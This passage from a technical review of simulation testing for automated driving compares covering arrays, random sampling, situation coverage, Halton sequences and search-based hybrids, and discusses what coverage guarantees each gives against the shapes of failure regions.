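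A near tie is unsurprising here. Each continuous parameter, such as speed or rain, had just three levels. If a tester draws them independently, 80 random scenarios have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a given pair of levels from two of these parameters. The faults were also easy to trigger. The tool that made the mutants inverts a signal, fixes it at zero or adds a constant to it. Such a fault can affect every scene in which the function uses the signal, so an experiment with these faults can hardly reveal an advantage in finding rare combinations.

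The choice of levels can matter more than whether a set covers all pairs. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, compared three ways of setting the continuous parameters of a cruise control with 50 mutants:

| Values of the continuous parameters | Scenarios for pairwise coverage | Mutants exposed |
|---|---|---|
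| One fixed value per range, chosen by experts | 80 | baseline |
| A random value from each range, drawn afresh for every scenario | 80 | significantly more (p < 0.005) |
| A random value from the whole span of the parameter | 30 | about the same as the baseline |

In the 30-scenario sets, the array covered only pairs that did not depend on particular continuous values, and the speeds and rain were random. These sets did as well as sets using the experts' values, with fewer than half as many scenarios. The researchers explain that no fixed value represents its range in every scene, because the speed worth testing is different on a straight road than in a sharp bend. In Birkemeyer and Schaefer's later trial with 62 mutants, however, random values helped only in the sets of seven scenarios, and the sets of 80 had similar median scores.

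Redrawing the values until some traffic came into range improved the scores further. A cruise control on an empty road has nothing to react to, so a scenario without traffic wastes a simulation no matter which pairs of values it covers.

*Selective Sampling* tested whether test sets should account separately for the number of things in a scene, again with 50 mutants of each system. For the cruise control, sets spread evenly across busy and quiet scenes had higher median scores than sets chosen for interaction coverage. For emergency braking, interaction coverage did equally well or slightly better. Scores varied more among the evenly spread sets.

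### Situation coverage

A group at the University of York has compared random testing with situation coverage, a looser relative of the covering array. Situation coverage is the share of a list of situations that a set of tests puts the vehicle through. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) gives the example of 15 junction shapes and four kinds of road user (car, bicycle, lorry and pedestrian), which make 60 situations if the ego car must meet each kind of road user at each junction shape.

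The list describes the vehicle's surroundings rather than how its software works, which is useful when the software's designers did not anticipate a situation. Proma and Alexander imagine a courier robot in a corridor with two people carrying a large sheet of glass. The robot detects both people, mistakes the space between them for a gap and drives into the glass. Tests based on the robot's components might never include this situation, because no component was designed to handle it.

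*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) applies the idea in a test generator for the driving simulator CARLA. The generator counts how often it has used each level of each parameter, such as heavy rain or a certain position at the junction, and prioritizes levels it has used less. This evens out the levels of each parameter separately but does not guarantee that every pair of levels from different parameters is tested together, so the results below concern a weaker method than a pairwise array.

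The car under test approaches a T-junction where another vehicle appears. A pre-trained neural network finds the other vehicle in the camera image, and the car brakes if the vehicle is close and near enough to the middle of the picture. Tahir and Alexander seeded three faults and reported that the generator and random testing triggered about the same number. Proma and Alexander read the same data as favouring random testing. They suspected that the faults had been too easy to find, so they repeated the experiment with milder ones:

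| Setting | Normal value | Tahir and Alexander's fault | Proma and Alexander's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the network needs before a detection counts | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Part of the image in which a vehicle counts as a hazard | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Distance at which the car brakes | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Random testing revealed faults better than the generator in both sets, although the generator had been expected to do better once the faults were harder to find. The two methods were comparable for the fault that narrowed the image area. Without any seeded fault, they led to about the same number of failures in two of the three runs, and random testing led to many more in the other.

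The experiment is too noisy to rank the methods with much confidence. With the braking distance reduced, the generator's tests produced 27 failures, fewer than with no fault, even though a car that brakes later should not crash less often. Proma and Alexander suggest the simple algorithm and the single camera as possible reasons. The car also failed regularly in its normal state, so the count includes failures caused by existing weaknesses as well as by the seeded fault. Comparing the faulty and normal cars on identical scenes would separate the two.

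### Learned policies

None of these systems is an end-to-end learned policy. The York car comes closest because it relies on a trained detector, but its seeded faults were in the hand-written settings that control its response to a detection, not in the network's weights or training data. The trials therefore measure how well each method finds mistakes in the code around a network, which may differ from how well it finds situations the network handles badly. Tuncali and colleagues' jaywalking trials also use a learned detector, but they compare ways of combining an array with a search over continuous parameters.

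A search of recent preprints found no comparison from 2025 or 2026 between covering arrays and random sampling on an end-to-end policy. Much of the recent research is instead about generating scenes with language models and other generative systems. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of scenario generation, with an emphasis on work since 2023, and found no standard metrics for evaluating the results. Without a shared metric, a new generator is hard to compare with a covering array from another group's experiment.

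Pairwise coverage does appear in recent work as a way of judging a finished set of tests. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a measure for simulators that resemble world models, which are learned models of how a scene develops. It sorts each run along six dimensions: operating conditions, interaction between road users, level of risk, the car's behaviour, type of failure, and whether the run is valid as evidence. The score is

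Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair

where Cov_d is the share of categories in dimension d that the runs contain, w_d is the weight of that dimension, and the weights add up to 1. Cov_pair is the corresponding share for selected pairs of dimensions, such as behaviour with type of failure. The tester chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much the single dimensions count against the pairs.

Unlike the parameters of a covering array, some of these categories are known only after the run. A tester can set the fog in advance, but not a late swerve that ends in a side collision. The score also depends partly on how badly the policy drives, because full coverage of the failure dimension requires at least one failure of every listed type. The same scenes can therefore score lower on a safer policy.

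## Combining covering arrays with search over continuous parameters

A covering array tests only the speeds and distances that somebody has listed. Suppose the car in the jaywalking scene hits the pedestrian only in fog and only at walking speeds between 3.2 and 3.6 km/h. If the tester lists walking speeds of 2, 3, 4 and 5 km/h, an array of any strength will miss the collision. Listing more speeds would narrow the gaps between them but add many rows, and some gap would always remain.

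Several research groups therefore use the covering array only for parameters with natural levels, such as fog or car colour, and choose speeds and distances in another way. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly recommends combinatorial testing as one way to cover static features such as the road layout, but describes the possible movements of traffic as too numerous to explore exhaustively.

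### Drawing a random value from each range

The simplest hybrid method replaces each level with a range. The tester might divide walking speeds from 1 to 5 km/h into four ranges, each 1 km/h wide. The array covers every pair that includes a range, and a program draws a speed for each row from that row's range. In the example, the dangerous speeds fill 40% of the range from 3 to 4 km/h, so a foggy row with that range has a 40% chance of causing the collision. On average, about six of the 47 rows combine fog with a given speed range, and six foggy rows in the 3 to 4 km/h range have a 95% chance of including at least one collision (1 − 0.6⁶).

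The guarantee now applies to ranges. If the car fails at every speed in the range whenever there is fog, the tests are certain to find the fault. If it fails in only part of the range, they find the fault only when a speed from that part is drawn. Each new draw gives another chance of this, whereas rerunning fixed levels repeats the same speeds.

In *Scenario Sampling for Cyber Physical Systems using Combinatorial Testing*, Yamada, Eberhart and colleagues describe a small language for writing such tests. In one of their examples, each of two obstacles is in front of the car or behind it, and is stationary, moving forwards or moving backwards. Nine tests cover every pair of these options, and a program fills in the exact positions and speeds at random. They point out that constraints become harder to handle. Whether two obstacles overlap depends on their exact positions, so a rule about ranges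 can easily forbid too much or too little. They leave open how well the method finds failures.

Birkemeyer and colleagues call a scenario semi-concrete if its discrete parameters have values but its continuous ones still have only ranges. They ran their test sets on 50 faulty versions of a cruise control, and most sets exposed between half and nine-tenths of them. Random values for the continuous parameters exposed more faults than the experts' fixed values, both in the pairwise sets of 80 scenarios and in very small sets. Five scenarios with random values from the whole span of each parameter exposed more faults than seven scenarios with the experts' values (p = 0.042).

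Redrawing the values until traffic came into view clearly helped only the sets of five scenarios (p = 0.03). The pairwise sets improved slightly, but chance could easily explain the improvements (p = 0.5 and 0.9). Redrawing probably helped these sets less because they are larger and already include enough scenes with traffic.

Zhou and colleagues describe a version that draws the values from real-world distributions, clusters similar scenarios and tests only the centre of each cluster. This saves simulations but weakens both kinds of guarantee. A cluster's centre is an average, so it may be harmless even if the scenarios around it are dangerous. A pair that occurs in only one scenario may also go untested. The 3/n limit does not apply to the centres because they are not independent random draws.

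### Searching from the rows that nearly failed

Random draws make no use of earlier results. Sim-ATAV, the testing framework that Tuncali and colleagues built for the jaywalking scene, uses them to decide where to look next. Each trial has 200 simulations:

1. The simulator runs the 47 rows of the pairwise array, with the two vehicle positions and the walking speed at one of their four levels.
2. The software scores each run by how nearly the car broke the safety rule and ranks the rows by how close their scores are to zero.
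3. It takes the row closest to zero, keeps its 13 discrete values, such as colours and fog, and varies the two positions and the walking speed over their full ranges for up to 50 simulations.
4. It moves to the next closest row and repeats the search until the remaining 153 simulations run out, which allows three full searches and three runs of a fourth.

The safety rule must hold at every moment, so the worst moment determines the run's score. If an obstacle ahead is 4 metres beyond the minimum permitted distance at one moment, 1.5 metres beyond it at the next and 2 metres after that, the run scores 1.5. A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish this run from one whose smallest margin was 20 metres.

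Tuncali and colleagues looked for scores near zero because their simple controller made serious collisions easy to find. A run in which the car barely avoids or barely causes a collision shows the designer where safe behaviour ends. It is also more likely to involve a collision that a better system could have prevented.

They compared three ways of spending the 200 simulations, with 20 trials of each:

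| Method | First 47 simulations | Other 153 simulations | Average closeness to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alone | random values for all parameters | random values for all parameters | worst |
| Array and random | pairwise array | random positions and speeds from the best rows | middle |
| Array and simulated annealing | pairwise array | guided search from the best rows | best |

Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current positions and speed and keeps it if the score moves closer to zero. It sometimes keeps a change that makes the score worse, to avoid getting stuck at the first good result, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

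One annealing search started from the array row in which the neural network missed a white vehicle but the hand-written controller compensated by steering around it. The search kept that row's colours and other discrete values, and found positions and a walking speed at which the controller could not compensate for the same missed detection, which led to a rear-end collision.

The experiment does not show that covering every pair caused the improvement, because the two array methods also concentrated on the most promising scenes and the random method did not. Starting with 47 random runs and then searching from the best of them would have separated the two effects, but Tuncali and colleagues did not try this. They also measured only how close the best run came to the boundary, not how many different weaknesses each method found.

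The pairwise guarantee comes only from the first 47 simulations. If the other 153 produce no collisions, the tester learns only that this search found none. The 3/n limit does not apply to an annealing search, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) extended the framework to lidar and radar and to searches over how other road users move. In one illustration, the driver ahead chooses an acceleration at each of 201 moments. If the only choices were to speed up or brake, a pairwise array would need 11 rows. But it would guarantee only that every combination of choices at any two moments is tested, and a dangerous manoeuvre might require braking at ten moments in a row. A search can look for such a manoeuvre directly, but it is not guaranteed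 to find it.

### Adding vehicles to a scene

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used *ComOpT*, which searches by adding traffic, to test Apollo 6, Baidu's open-source driving software. The tool mainly tests planning and control, so the results provide little information about Apollo's neural detectors.

ComOpT begins with abstract scenarios, each combining one option from every category, such as the weather, the shape of the road and the car's manoeuvre. An optimization program picks each new scenario to add as many untested pairs of options as possible. ComOpT then finds a matching place on a map of San Francisco and draws the exact values, mostly at random. For example, "cloudy" allows any cloud cover between 0.3 and 1.0.

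If nothing goes wrong in the simulation, ComOpT picks a point on the car's recorded path, such as where it changed lanes, and adds a vehicle that should get there just before the car does. If the car reached that point after six seconds and the new vehicle drives at 10 metres a second, the new vehicle starts about 60 metres away from it. The next attempt moves the starting position back if the new vehicle arrived much too early, or forward if it arrived too late. The total number of vehicles stays within the abstract scenario's range, so the scene still counts as the same combination of options.

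Li and colleagues generated 15 abstract scenarios and three concrete versions of each:

| Scenarios | Total | With any problem | With a collision or near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding vehicles | 45 | 39 (87%) | 5 (11%) |
| After adding vehicles | 273 | 243 (89%) | 130 (48%) |

Adding vehicles made dangerous outcomes four times as common. But the new vehicles aimed for the car's path, sometimes braking abruptly in front of it, and the counts don't separate collisions that Apollo could have avoided from those it couldn't. Some of the other problems came from differences between the simulator's map and Apollo's own. ComOpT placed first among more than 110 teams in a 2021 testing competition, but the paper includes no comparison with random scenarios.

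The first stage guarantees that the scenarios include every possible pair of options only if it runs until no pair is missing. Li and colleagues stopped at 15 scenarios and do not report full coverage, so their trial may not have had even that guarantee.

### Spreading points evenly

Another approach is to spread the tests so that no large gaps remain. Random points tend to clump and leave gaps. A Halton sequence avoids this by calculating each point from its position in the sequence. For the first coordinate, the program writes the position in base 2, reverses the digits and puts them after "0.". Positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 10 and 11 in base 2, which become 0.1, 0.01 and 0.11, or 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Each new value falls in a gap between earlier ones or at either end of the range. The second coordinate uses base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3 and 1/9, and further coordinates use the next prime numbers.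 The program then scales each coordinate to the parameter's range, so for speeds from 1 to 5 km/h, a value of 3/4 means 4 km/h.

*Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) combines Halton sequences with t-way coverage. It measures gaps by dispersion, the volume of the largest empty box with sides parallel to the axes, as a share of the parameter space.

They tested an end-to-end learned policy, a neural network that drives from camera images. A pedestrian crossed the road at 2 to 10 metres a second when the car was 30 to 60 metres away. The network had trained on only 403 samples, all with pedestrians who walked at 1 metre a second. Each method had 100 simulations:

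| Method | Largest gap | Runs with a collision | Fastest collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.2% | 7% | 10.5 m/s |
| Halton | 4.1% | 10% | 11.3 m/s |
| Random, then search for faster collisions | 10.9% | 13% | 11.1 m/s |
| Halton, then search for faster collisions | 4.3% | 20% | 11.9 m/s |
| Random, then search near close calls | 12.6% | 13% | 10.5 m/s |
| Halton, then search near close calls | 4.3% | 13% | 11.4 m/s |

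The methods with a search spread 85 simulations over the space and used the other 15 to take three annealing steps from each of the five best results. The search for faster collisions often started from runs that had already failed, so many of its collisions probably come from the same weakness. The difference between 7% and 10% is weak evidence for Halton sequences. If 10% of all possible scenes led to a collision, 100 random runs would still produce seven or fewer collisions about one time in five.

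The dispersion does provide a guarantee. Because the largest gap is 4.1%, the 100 Halton points must hit any failure region that contains a rectangle larger than that. A region 1 metre per second wide and 10 metres long would be just large enough. The points could miss a region without such a rectangle, such as a thin diagonal band. If 100 random runs had all passed, the tester could have said with 95% confidence that less than 3% of scenes fail, whatever the shape of the failure region. Halton points, like covering arrays, are guaranteed to hit only failure regions of a certain shape.

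For discrete parameters, Paracosm draws values at random instead of building a covering array, so it covers all t-way combinations only with high probability. This made little difference in a cruise-control experiment with two possible lane counts and four possible colours for the car ahead, because the chance that 100 random tests would miss at least one of the eight combinations was about 1 in 80,000.

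The weakness is in how the method combines discrete and continuous parameters. Majumdar and colleagues' definition appears to require small gaps for each combination of discrete values separately. They report a largest gap of 4.3% for the 100 cruise-control tests, but there are eight combinations, so at least one had 12 tests or fewer. If we cut the space into 13 equal slices, 12 tests leave at least one slice empty, so the largest gap for that combination is at least 1/13, or 7.7%. The 4.3% can therefore apply only to all the tests together, and a large range of speeds may have gone untested with, say, a yellow car on a four-lane road.

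### Halton sequences and a learned policy in CARLA

*Automated Scenario Generation Using Halton Sequences* (Ferree, 2021) compares Halton points with ordinary random points on a driving policy called Learning by Cheating, in the CARLA simulator. The policy's developers first trained a network that "cheated" by using the simulator's exact data about the road and the other vehicles. They then trained a second network, which sees only the image from a forward camera, to imitate the first.

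Ferree varied ten weather and light settings, such as fog density and the height of the sun, and ran 800 scenarios of each kind. The policy's score in a run is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each mistake. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5 and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7, so a policy that completes 80% of the route and makes each mistake once scores 28.

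| | Halton | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 9.36 | 8.79 |
| Scenarios until the average stayed within 5% of its final value | 381 | 673 |
| Average height of the sun (ideal value 0°) | 0.06° | −3.82° |

In both sets, the policy drove very badly at night and in thick fog. Ferree concluded that the Halton set described the policy's abilities in fewer scenarios. The Halton set did cover the settings more evenly, and a slight excess of night scenes in the random set may have lowered its average.

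But the advantage in speed could easily be luck. The scores vary so much that the average of 800 independent scenarios has a standard error of about 0.5 points. This is larger than the 5% margin, so another random set could have settled much earlier or later. Ferree also ran the same 50 scenarios four times and got averages between 7.02 and 9.25. One scenario scored 89.40, 2.93, 33.32 and 2.95. A single pass in a scenario like this one doesn't guarantee that the policy can handle it, even if the set of tests is perfectly spaced.

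Halton sequences can also fail badly if the tester adjusts them wrongly. With many parameters, neighbouring coordinates start to rise together, so programs often skip points or shuffle digits. In one attempt, Ferree skipped 1,000 points after each one used, and the setting for rain stayed between 63.65 and 72.71 on a scale from 0 to 100. The program was using every 1,001st point, and 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13. Rain was the fifth parameter, which uses base 11. Moving forward by a multiple of 11 never changes the last digit in base 11, so every value stayed in the same eleventh of the range. The settings that used bases 7 and 13 had the same problem. Ferree noticed it by plotting the values, and for the comparison used a shuffled sequence that skipped only the first 20 points.

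The benefit also shrinks as parameters are added. In a robotics study, *Improving Efficiency of Sampling-based Motion Planning via Message-Passing Monte Carlo* (2024), Halton points in ten dimensions were at most twice as evenly spread as random points, and small sets of Halton points could be less evenly spread than random ones.

### Recent methods and what they assume between tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 continues to combine discrete options with continuous ranges. Several methods divide each range into bins and report how many they have tested, but full coverage can mean different things. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) sets bin sizes by how dangerous the conditions are, and accepts a test set only if it includes every combination of bins. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts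 the tested bins of each parameter separately and combines the counts into one index. It treats an index close to 1 as a sign that the tests explore the relevant combinations of parameters, but separate counts cannot show this. For example, with five parameters of ten bins each, ten runs can cover every bin while testing only 10% of the pairs of bins from different parameters.

A covered bin may also have had very few tests. In *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe tests for an autonomous shuttle bus at the University of Waterloo. They go through the discrete options in a tree and sample continuous values, such as errors in the bus's estimate of a pedestrian's position, around chosen levels. If a scenario passes their "3-sigma" check, they call it statistically 99.7% safe. That percentage is the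 share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of its mean. It is a probability of safety only if the errors follow that distribution and the bus is safe at every point in that range, including untested ones. To support the same figure without these assumptions, a tester would need about 1,000 random runs without a failure.

Other recent methods rely on search alone. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) tests a motion planner by fitting a statistical model to the safety scores from earlier tests and using it to choose the next continuous values. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) searches discrete and continuous features together, such as three levels of light and the driver's weight. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*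 (2026) looks for dangerous scenarios that differ from one another, because searches tend to find the same crash repeatedly. None of these searches guarantees that any given pair of options gets tested. *Drivora* (2026) should make it easier to compare them fairly with the hybrid methods, because it connects 12 driving systems to a common set of testing tools, although its developers leave a broad evaluation to future work.

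A tester can extend a result to untested speeds only by assuming something about how the system behaves between the tested ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) names smoothness as an important assumption. Suppose that a run at a walking speed of 3 km/h has a safety margin of 1.5 metres, and that the margin changes by at most 3 metres per km/h. Then every speed between 2.5 and 3.5 km/h is safe, provided that nothing else changes. The score would then guarantee safety across that range as well as guide the search. But somebody has to establish the limit of 3 metres per km/h, which is difficult for a neural network because the margin can drop suddenly if a slightly different image makes the network miss the pedestrian.

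Testers can also assume that some conditions are always harder than others. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines a covering array with tests at the edges of each continuous range. Its example is that a slippery road is never easier than one with good grip. If this holds for the whole system, a system that passes on the most slippery road would also pass on the others.

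The assumption is reasonable for the physics of braking but can be wrong for a learned policy. In Majumdar and colleagues' cruise-control experiment, the car had 12 collisions in light fog and none in dense fog. In 15 of the 49 dense-fog tests, it moved less than 5 metres. A tester who counted only collisions and assumed that dense fog was the hardest case would have seen no collisions in the dense-fog tests and concluded that the car was safe in light fog too.

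## When the parameters do not describe where a learned policy fails

NIST recommends covering arrays for self-driving cars as well as for ordinary software. Its web page *Autonomous Systems*, updated in June 2026, starts from modified condition/decision coverage, the usual standard for life-critical aviation software. The standard requires tests that produce every possible outcome of each decision in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Meeting the standard typically takes 85% to 90% of the development budget, or more. For a neural network, this is nearly impossible because the network has no written decisions.

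NIST therefore proposes measuring how much of the input space the tests cover. It concludes that testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations "can provide high assurance", because all or nearly all of the counted failures involve at most six factors. Its example is a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which it traces to four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

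Those counts come from hand-written programs, and nobody has made a similar count for learned driving policies. Klück and colleagues, who ran the braking trials, write that the strength needed for driving functions "remains an open question". *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, assumes for its method that most failures need few factors, but does not present this as a finding about networks.

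The crash does not establish that the four factors were enough to cause it. NIST cites a statement by the manufacturer and a press release from the US accident investigators, both published after the crash. Every feature of the scene has a particular level in any single crash, so the crash alone can't isolate the features that caused it. One run of the jaywalking scene, for example, contains 1,820 four-way combinations, and a collision in that run does not show which of them mattered, or whether only four features did. To show that the four factors were enough, a tester would have to recreate them many times while varying everything else, and get a crash each time. To catch the problem beforehand, a tester would also have needed truck height and viewing angle in the input model.

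Simulation time need not rule out a large covering array. A 7-way array for the jaywalking scene needs at least 5⁷ = 78,125 rows. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) report that their scenarios in the CARLA simulator took about 13 minutes each on average. At that rate, 78,125 runs would take almost two years on one computer, but about a week on a hundred. A bigger concern is whether the policy's failures are triggered by the combinations of parameter values that the array is guaranteed to include.

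### The shapes an array must hit

All possible settings of a scene form a grid with one axis for each parameter. With three parameters, the grid is a block of small cubes. Fixing the level of one parameter picks out a flat slice of the block, fixing two picks out a straight line of cubes, and fixing all three picks out a single cube. A covering array of strength t has at least one test in every region picked out by fixing the levels of t parameters. If the failure region contains one of these regions, some test fails. If it doesn't, every test may pass, however large the failure region is.

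Failure regions in driving can easily run diagonally across the grid of test parameters. Suppose the car hits the jaywalker only if both reach the same spot at the same moment. A faster pedestrian then has to start later or farther away to be hit, so the dangerous settings form a slanted band. Fixing the walking speed does not guarantee a collision, because the car's starting position also matters. Each further parameter that shifts the timing adds one more setting to the smallest combination that always leads to a crash. In a network that reads the whole camera image, almost every visible feature could shift the boundary of the failure region a little.

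### A large region that every row misses

Suppose the ten two-level parameters in the 13-row array are driving conditions, such as glare, rain or worn lane markings, with 0 for normal and 1 for adverse. Suppose also that a policy copes with up to five adverse conditions, crashes with six to nine, and stops safely with all ten because it can see so little. Stopping is plausible, since the cruise control that Majumdar and colleagues tested barely moved in many of its dense-fog runs. The row counts below are for the corrected array, which has a 1 for parameter 8 in test 7 where the figure by Kuhn and colleagues has a 0.

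| Adverse conditions | Possible situations | Rows of the array | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 176 | 1 | pass |
| 4 | 210 | 5 | pass |
| 5 | 252 | 6 | pass |
| 6 to 9 | 385 | 0 | crash |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | pass |

All 13 tests pass, although the policy crashes in 385 of the 1,024 situations, or 38%. Thirteen tests drawn uniformly at random would all pass with probability (639/1,024)¹³, or about 0.2%.

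Even at strength six, a tester could cover every combination and see no crash, although the policy crashes in 385 situations. The other 639 situations, in which it does not crash, contain every six-way combination. If at most five of the six fixed conditions are adverse, setting the other four to normal gives a situation that passes. If all six are adverse, the situation with all ten conditions adverse contains the combination, and it passes too. The guarantee begins to apply at strength seven, because a combination of six adverse conditions and one normal one always causes a crash.

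The 13-row array misses the whole region partly by bad luck, because 1 means "adverse" for every parameter. If the tester tosses a coin for each parameter to decide which level to call 1, the array keeps its three-way coverage and misses the region for only 7 of the 1,024 possible results: the one that changes nothing, and the six that turn a row with five 1s into a row of all 1s. The chance of missing the region is then 0.7%, not far from the 0.2% for random tests. The coin tosses are worthwhile because a tester who fills in a table by hand is quite likely to put the normal level first every time.

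The comparison reverses if the policy crashes whenever three particular conditions are adverse, whatever the other seven are. The array then always finds the fault. The fault affects an eighth of all situations, so thirteen random tests miss it with probability (7/8)¹³, or about 18%. The chance that random tests find a fault depends on the size of the failure region, while an array's success depends on the region's shape. For this reason, as Tuncali and colleagues note, testers typically use arrays to supplement methods such as uniform random testing.

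### Variables missing from the table

Setting a level for every listed parameter still leaves many details open. A cell is the set of all concrete situations that have the same level for every listed parameter. If two runs from the same cell end differently, something outside the input model caused the difference, and we can call it a hidden variable.

Suppose the car hits the jaywalker whenever Vehicle 2 is white, the pedestrian's shirt is black and the pedestrian leans forward. Posture is not in the table, and the simulator makes the pedestrian lean forward in 2% of runs. The tester therefore sees a failure in about 2% of the runs that combine a white Vehicle 2 with a black shirt. Any given pair of values from two five-level parameters appears about twice on average in the 47-row array, so one pass through the array has about a 96% chance of missing the fault.

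The pair must occur in 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Each row of the array contains one of the 25 combinations of the two colours, so a given combination appears in one row out of 25 on average, as in random tests. The tester therefore needs about 3,725 runs with the array, compared with 3,744 random runs. The array still guarantees that every pair appears, but this adds almost nothing after 3,744 random runs, which contain each such pair about 150 times.

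Rerunning the same 47 rows can be worse than random testing. If white and black meet in only one row, the tester needs 149 passes, or 7,003 runs. If they meet in three rows, 50 passes are enough. Shuffling the levels before each pass evens out these differences between pairs.

If the tester notices that a cell gives mixed results and traces them to posture, the tester can add posture as a seventeenth parameter. A combination of three listed levels then always leads to a crash, so a three-way array is certain to find the fault. Repeating tests does not help with a hidden variable that never changes, such as the height of the sun in this scene.

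The choice of parameters also determines what a given strength means. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a paper about models that answer questions about images, shows this with altered pictures and questions. Suppose a tester has 20 versions of each, made from four kinds of alteration at five degrees of severity. If "picture version" and "question version" are the two parameters, pairwise coverage takes all 400 combinations. If kind and severity are separate parameters for both the picture and the question, there are four parameters and 25 tests are enough, yet either set of tests can be reported as 100% pairwise coverage.

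### Simulators with hidden variables

The simulators themselves contain hidden variables. In CARLA, according to Foster and colleagues, pedestrians move at random even when two runs start from the same random seed. CARLA also cannot place a pedestrian if the starting point is already occupied. A tester who requests 50 pedestrians may therefore get 46, and by default the simulator does not record how many appeared. The combination that the tester marks as covered then differs slightly from the one the policy faced.

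Estimates of how often this changes a verdict vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, meaning they can pass in one run and fail in the next, depending on how failure was defined. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites other researchers who found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky because of bugs and the rendering software.

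The policy can add its own randomness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a control system whose behaviour varies because a generative model produces its actions. Results also differ between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in two simulators and trusting the verdicts more when they agree. This should catch errors specific to one simulator, though both can still give the same wrong verdict.

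Foster and colleagues try to use statistics to work around hidden variables. Suppose a tester wants to know how the amount of traffic around the car affects its rule violations, but an unrecorded traffic jam influences both. The tester can use the number of vehicles requested, which the jam does not affect. If requesting ten more vehicles adds five to the traffic and 0.1 violations per trip, then each extra vehicle causes 0.1 / 5 = 0.02 violations per trip. This works if the effects are roughly linear and the requested number affects violations only through the traffic that appears. In the CARLA case study, the method gave reliable results without the missing data. But it estimates average effects, so it cannot rule out a rare combination of conditions that always leads to a crash.

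### Guarantees for other shapes

Random tests can hit every large region of a whole family at once, provided that the family is not too varied. Suppose it has M regions, each containing at least a share ε of all situations. A sample of n independent tests misses any particular region with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so it misses at least one of them with probability at most M(1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

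n ≥ ln(M/δ) / −ln(1 − ε)

Mathematicians call a set of points that hits every such region an epsilon-net. Because M appears inside a logarithm, enlarging the family costs surprisingly little. The following table gives the number of random tests for ten two-level conditions, if each region covers at least an eighth of the situations and the tester wants a 95% chance of hitting all of them:

| Family of failure regions | Regions | Random tests |
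|---|---|---|
| One region, fixed before the sample is drawn | 1 | 23 |
| Every three-way combination | 960 | 74 |
| Every counting rule | at most 3.9 million | 137 |

A counting rule here is any rule of the form "the policy fails if between a and b of these conditions hold". It can use any of the ten conditions and count either level of each. Every three-way combination fits this form, with a and b both equal to three, and so does the earlier failure with six to nine adverse conditions. The 137 random tests are about ten times the number of rows in the array, but they protect against both failures in the worked example.

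An epsilon-net is also useful when a developer tests many versions of a policy. If one fresh sample shows no failures, the tester can apply the 3/n limit. That limit no longer holds if the developer keeps retraining the policy and reusing the sample, but an epsilon-net still contains a scene from every large region in the family, whichever policy fails there. This helps only if the new policy's failure region also belongs to the family. Training on the test scenes can violate that condition, because the policy may learn to pass those scenes and still fail everywhere around them.

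Some families, such as all boxes in a space of speeds and distances, contain infinitely many regions. The number of tests needed then grows roughly in proportion to the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its regions can split into two groups in every possible way. With ten parameters, the VC dimension is 20 for boxes and 11 for regions with a flat boundary. For the regions that a neural network can mark out, it grows at least as fast as the number of weights. With 60 million weights and regions that cover 1% of situations, a guarantee of this kind would take billions of tests. The method is therefore practical only if the tester has some reason to believe that the failure region is much simpler than the network.

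A tester can avoid assumptions about shape by extending the smoothness assumption from walking speed to every parameter. With ten continuous parameters, for example, the tester scales each to run from 0 to 1, divides each range into ten equal steps, and runs one simulation at the centre of each of the resulting 10¹⁰ boxes. Every possible situation then lies within 0.05 of a tested one in every parameter. If changing every parameter by at most h changes the safety margin by at most 20h metres, the margin in any situation is within 1 metre of the margin in the nearest test. So if every test has a margin of more than 1 metre, no situation in the space leads to a collision.

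This guarantee would be much stronger than that of an array or a random sample, since it allows no exceptions. But it takes ten billion simulations, while a pairwise array for ten parameters with ten levels each has 172 rows. Halving the step size would multiply the number of simulations by 1,024. The figure of 20 metres is also invented, and a true one is as hard to establish for a neural network here as it was when only walking speed varied.

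### Where four learned policies failed

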